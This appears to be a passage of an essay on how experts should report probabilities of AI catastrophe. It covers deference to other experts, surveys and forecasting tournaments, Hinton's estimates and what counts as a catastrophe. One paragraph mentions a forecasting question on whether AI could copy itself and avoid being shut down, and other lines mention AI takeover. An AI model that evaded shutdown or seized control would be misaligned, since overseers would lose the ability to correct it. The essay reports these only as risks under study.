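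Another reader simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, in which each person announced a mixture of their own estimate and the average guess so far. The more people relied on the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. But relying on it also made individual guesses more accurate, until the average made up about 78% of the mixture. The reader hadn't published the simulation and warned that the results depended on its assumptions. The two goals conflict only because each person uses one number both to inform the crowd and to guess accurately. If people announced their own estimates and bet on the mixture, the crowd could learn from everyone without making anyone's bet less accurate.

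Two numbers may not be enough. A commenter on Lewis's essay distinguished three: what your model of the problem implies, what you think after allowing for the ways such models go wrong, and what you think after also considering your peers' views. If Nadia has already corrected her number for her past mistakes, she should say so, because a reader who knows about those mistakes may otherwise correct for them again.

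Sam Clarke proposed a related rule in 2022, that people who give AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability) should say whom they are deferring to. In a survey that followed in October, 91 users of the EA Forum and the related site LessWrong named the people they deferred to most. Anyone could take part, so the survey can't show how common deference is. But names are useful to anyone collecting estimates, because they can reveal that a dozen estimates come largely from the same two people. Hinton's "everybody I know" doesn't help with this, since few listeners know who those people are.

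One forum writer suggests that experts should sometimes share a likelihood ratio instead of a probability. If the arguments multiplied Nadia's odds by 6, a listener who started at a probability of 0.01 and trusted her reading of them could multiply their own odds by 6 and reach about 0.06, without adopting her starting point. This suits experts who remember their starting probability, but most people who have spent years hearing about AI risk don't remember theirs.

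### What surveys collect

Many of the best-known figures for AI risk come from surveys, whose organisers rarely ask which kind of estimate people are giving. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

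AI Impacts didn't tell these researchers whether to set aside their colleagues' opinions or take them into account. The answers are therefore an unknown mixture, since some researchers could have given an impression they formed by working through the arguments, while others could have repeated a number from a podcast without ever thinking about them. The researchers answered separately, so the survey didn't expose them to each other's answers, but they work in one field and many will have known what its famous members think.

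The answers also depended on the wording. When AI Impacts left out the 100-year limit, the median was still 5%. When it asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, even though this outcome is narrower than the first and so can't be more likely. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, many of the answers were probably rough first thoughts rather than impressions in Grace's sense of a considered view.

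The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to collecting impressions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants first forecast alone and gave their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

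The forecasts from the first stage are fairly close to independent impressions, because nobody had yet heard from the other participants. But the participants knew what prominent people thought about AI, and the organisers hadn't told them to ignore it. The organisers also asked them to predict each other's forecasts on some questions, which probably kept other people's opinions in mind.

The later forecasts should be all-things-considered beliefs, yet four months of discussion, with incentives to persuade, changed them surprisingly little. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If the two groups had regarded each other as equals and split the difference, both would have ended at about 1.7%.

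They weren't necessarily irrational. The experts knew more about AI, and the superforecasters had better records, so each group had some independent reason to trust itself. They may also have just been stubborn. One participant later recalled completing the first stage, doing a little of the second without discussing anything with teammates, and sitting out the rest. If others did the same, some final forecasts could be unrevised first impressions.

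Even a large shift would have been hard to interpret. Suppose an expert's estimate falls from 10% to 4%. A superforecaster may have pointed out a flaw in an argument, which lowered both the expert's impression and their belief. Or the expert may still find the argument convincing but defer to the superforecasters because of their track records, which lowers only the belief. The institute could have distinguished these cases by asking everyone at the end for two numbers, one for their impression and one for their belief.

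In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. After long discussions, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute also runs a panel that repeatedly surveys the same experts. It publishes results along the way, so an expert may have read the others' answers to one round before answering the next. The answers could therefore start out close to independent impressions and gradually become adjusted beliefs, even if the questions stay the same.

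Surveys may also miss the people who give the highest numbers. A reader commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results* guessed at why two sets of results differed, suggesting that estimates with names attached may tend to be lower and that knowing who ran the survey may have influenced some respondents. The guess about names fits Hinton, who said he keeps his higher number to himself because others disagree.

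### What Nadia should tell a journalist

Suppose a journalist asks Nadia for her estimate. If Christensen's Independence principle is correct, her 0.40 is like an instrument reading, and anyone using it needs to know how reliable she is. She should mention that she spent a year studying the arguments, whether she reached 0.40 before or after talking to the researchers, and how accurate her earlier forecasts were. She can also explain why she finds the arguments convincing, but this gives the journalist no reason to trust her over the researchers, who know the same arguments and draw a different conclusion.

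In 2016, Hinton predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He later admitted, in an interview transcribed by Digital Watch, that he had been wrong by about a factor of three. Someone deciding how much to trust his estimates should consider this error. But this was only one forecast, and it was about how quickly hospitals would adopt AI rather than how dangerous AI would be.

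On Kelly's view, Nadia also needs to give her reasons, because how much her 0.40 should influence anyone depends partly on whether the arguments support it. People can't check that from the number alone. She could give the two probabilities she multiplied to get it, 0.8 and 0.5. A reader who knew the companies well might think 0.8 is too high a chance that they will build dangerous AI, and recalculate.

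In 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20%. He based this on several considerations, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within ten years and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else. An interviewer could have known to ask what it was only because he gave these figures along with the 20%.

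Most of the journalist's readers can't judge whether 0.8 is too high, so they need to know what the researchers think more than they need Nadia's reasons.

If Nadia's 0.40 rests on seemings, it gives her a starting point that other information can defeat. She already has such information in the researchers' estimates, so she would mislead the journalist if she reported how the arguments seem to her without mentioning those estimates. Some of her seemings are also vague, so she can't honestly give a figure more exact than "about 40%."

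Hinton's remarks to the BBC make good sense as a description of how things seem to him. He finds 10% not unreasonable and 1% silly. Someone could have both reactions without having a particular number in mind, and he might have found 15% or 25% not unreasonable too. A journalist who reports the remarks as "Hinton puts the risk at 10%" makes them more exact than they were.

Pre-emption matters more for Omar, who reached 0.70 after an afternoon of reading. If he recognises the researchers as authorities, he should believe 0.10. He can truthfully tell the journalist that the arguments struck him as alarming, but the useful answer is that he defers to the researchers. If they are authorities for Nadia too, rather than peers, her 0.15 is also too high, because she gave her own reading a sixth of the weight when it should have had none.

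Pre-emption also affects which of an expert's two numbers other people should use. Someone who defers to Hinton alone should adopt what he believes, which is presumably his 10 to 20%. If they adopt the "more than 50%" from If Anyone Builds It, they are deferring to a number that Hinton himself has adjusted. But someone combining his view with those of ten other experts should prefer the higher number, to avoid counting the others twice. Hinton can't know which kind of listener he has, which may be the best practical reason for him to give both numbers.

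### No track records

This advice about reliability depends on people being able to find out how reliable Nadia is. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts we know how far to trust them. No AI catastrophe of the kind Nadia has in mind has happened, and if one happens, nobody may survive to check her estimate.

Even reaching the end of the century safely would tell us little about which of her numbers was better. An estimate of 0.15 implies a 0.85 probability of that outcome, and an estimate of 0.40 implies 0.60, so the outcome would favour 0.15 by a factor of 0.85 / 0.60 ≈ 1.4. If we had thought the two numbers equally trustworthy, we would end up only about 59% confident that 0.15 was the better one. The outcome would favour an estimate of 0.001 even more, though whoever gave it might just have been lucky.

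Forecasters can be tested sooner on related questions. In its project with the 22 people who disagreed, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about the larger risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer will be some evidence of who understands AI's abilities. That evidence would bear on Nadia's 0.8, but much less on her 0.5, which depends on how well precautions work against systems that don't exist yet.

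Grace's suggestion of scoring impressions separately from beliefs would help here too. If Nadia gives both numbers for each short-term question, after fifty questions we could see whether her own impression adds anything to what the researchers think.

### Who has been listening to whom

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, said he thought the chance of human extinction within a decade was more than 10%. The next day Hinton told the BBC that 10% wasn't unreasonable. Semafor presented this as a leading scientist backing up the warning, and readers could naturally take it as two experts reaching the same conclusion.

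It may be worth much less than that. Hinton may have heard Hubinger's figure before the interview and been anchored by it. Hinton's usual 10 to 20% also includes the opinions of people he knows, some of whom work on AI safety. In 2025 he said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk about the number. If Musk formed his view partly by listening to people like Hinton, their agreement is even weaker evidence.

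Nadia doesn't know how far her five researchers have influenced one another either, but she can at least tell the journalist so.

### What counts as a catastrophe

People who give a probability of "doom" often have different outcomes in mind. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes two estimates that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made in 2023. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future by then. Either could appear in a headline as his estimate of AI catastrophe.

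Hinton's figures are similar, but they also refer to different outcomes. In April 2025 he gave 10 to 20% for AI taking over, in July about 20% for a catastrophe within 20 years, and in September 2026 around 10% for extinction. AI could take over without killing everybody, so someone who gives the same number for both either thinks a takeover would nearly always lead to extinction or isn't distinguishing the two. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave Axios an even vaguer estimate, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

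In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI were four to six times as high as those for extinction caused by AI. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%.

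This could undermine Nadia's reason for deferring. Suppose she means any outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, while the researchers mean the death of most people. If the ratio of the narrower risk to the broader one is the same for her as for Christiano, her 0.40 for the broader outcome corresponds to 0.40 × 20/46 ≈ 0.17 for the narrower one. That is close to the researchers' 0.10, so she should not have lowered her estimate for the broader outcome to 0.15. She should have asked the researchers what they meant before averaging any estimates.

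Some estimates also include an assumption about how society will respond. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single numbers for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If everyone assumes that high numbers mean the danger is unavoidable, people may give up on preventing it.

Nadia might, for example, give a probability of 0.60 if companies carry on as they are and 0.10 if governments step in, and think there is a 60% chance that companies will carry on. Her impression is then

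0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.40.

Someone who thinks the risk is 0.40 whatever governments do would report the same number as Nadia but should have a very different view of what is worth trying. The researchers might even share both of her conditional estimates and arrive at 0.10 because they are almost certain that governments will step in. They would then disagree with her only about politics, on which they may not be authorities.

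### How audiences hear a number

Axios observes that AI researchers may use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public takes it as a safety warning. It compares this to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes will end in catastrophe. Listeners assume that somebody has calculated a number like that.

People who quote Hinton's estimate rarely include his warnings that it is a guess or a gut feeling. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. He added that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

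Huang is right that no established method produces 10 to 20%, as Hinton himself had said. But Hinton's argument about the bus doesn't need an exact number. You would refuse to board at 5% or at 50%, so the argument only requires that the risk isn't tiny, which a rough judgement can support. The difference between his two numbers matters more to people who are comparing AI with other dangers or trying to work out what experts think. A guess that looks like a measurement is a real problem for them.

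If Nadia gives a large audience both numbers, a headline writer will probably choose one of them, and 40% is more striking than 15%. She can make this less likely by giving her all-things-considered belief of 15% first and describing the 40% as her own reading of the arguments, so that a person who quotes only her first sentence still reports what she believes. If her audience is forecasters who will combine her answer with others, she could start with the 40%.

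### A model report

Suppose that Nadia wrote down her 0.40 before she spoke to the researchers, that she has checked that they mean the same thing by "catastrophe", and that she got her estimate by multiplying 0.8 by 0.5. She could tell the journalist:

"I think there is roughly a 15% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity this century. When I weigh the arguments myself, I get about 40%, because I think companies will probably build AI that could do it and I give their precautions an even chance of failing. I reached that number before I spoke to five researchers who put the risk near 10%. I then moved most of the way towards their estimate because they know the arguments as well as I do, although I can't tell how much they have influenced each other. None of us has a track record on anything like this. If you are also averaging in their estimates, I would rather you used my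 40% than my 15%."
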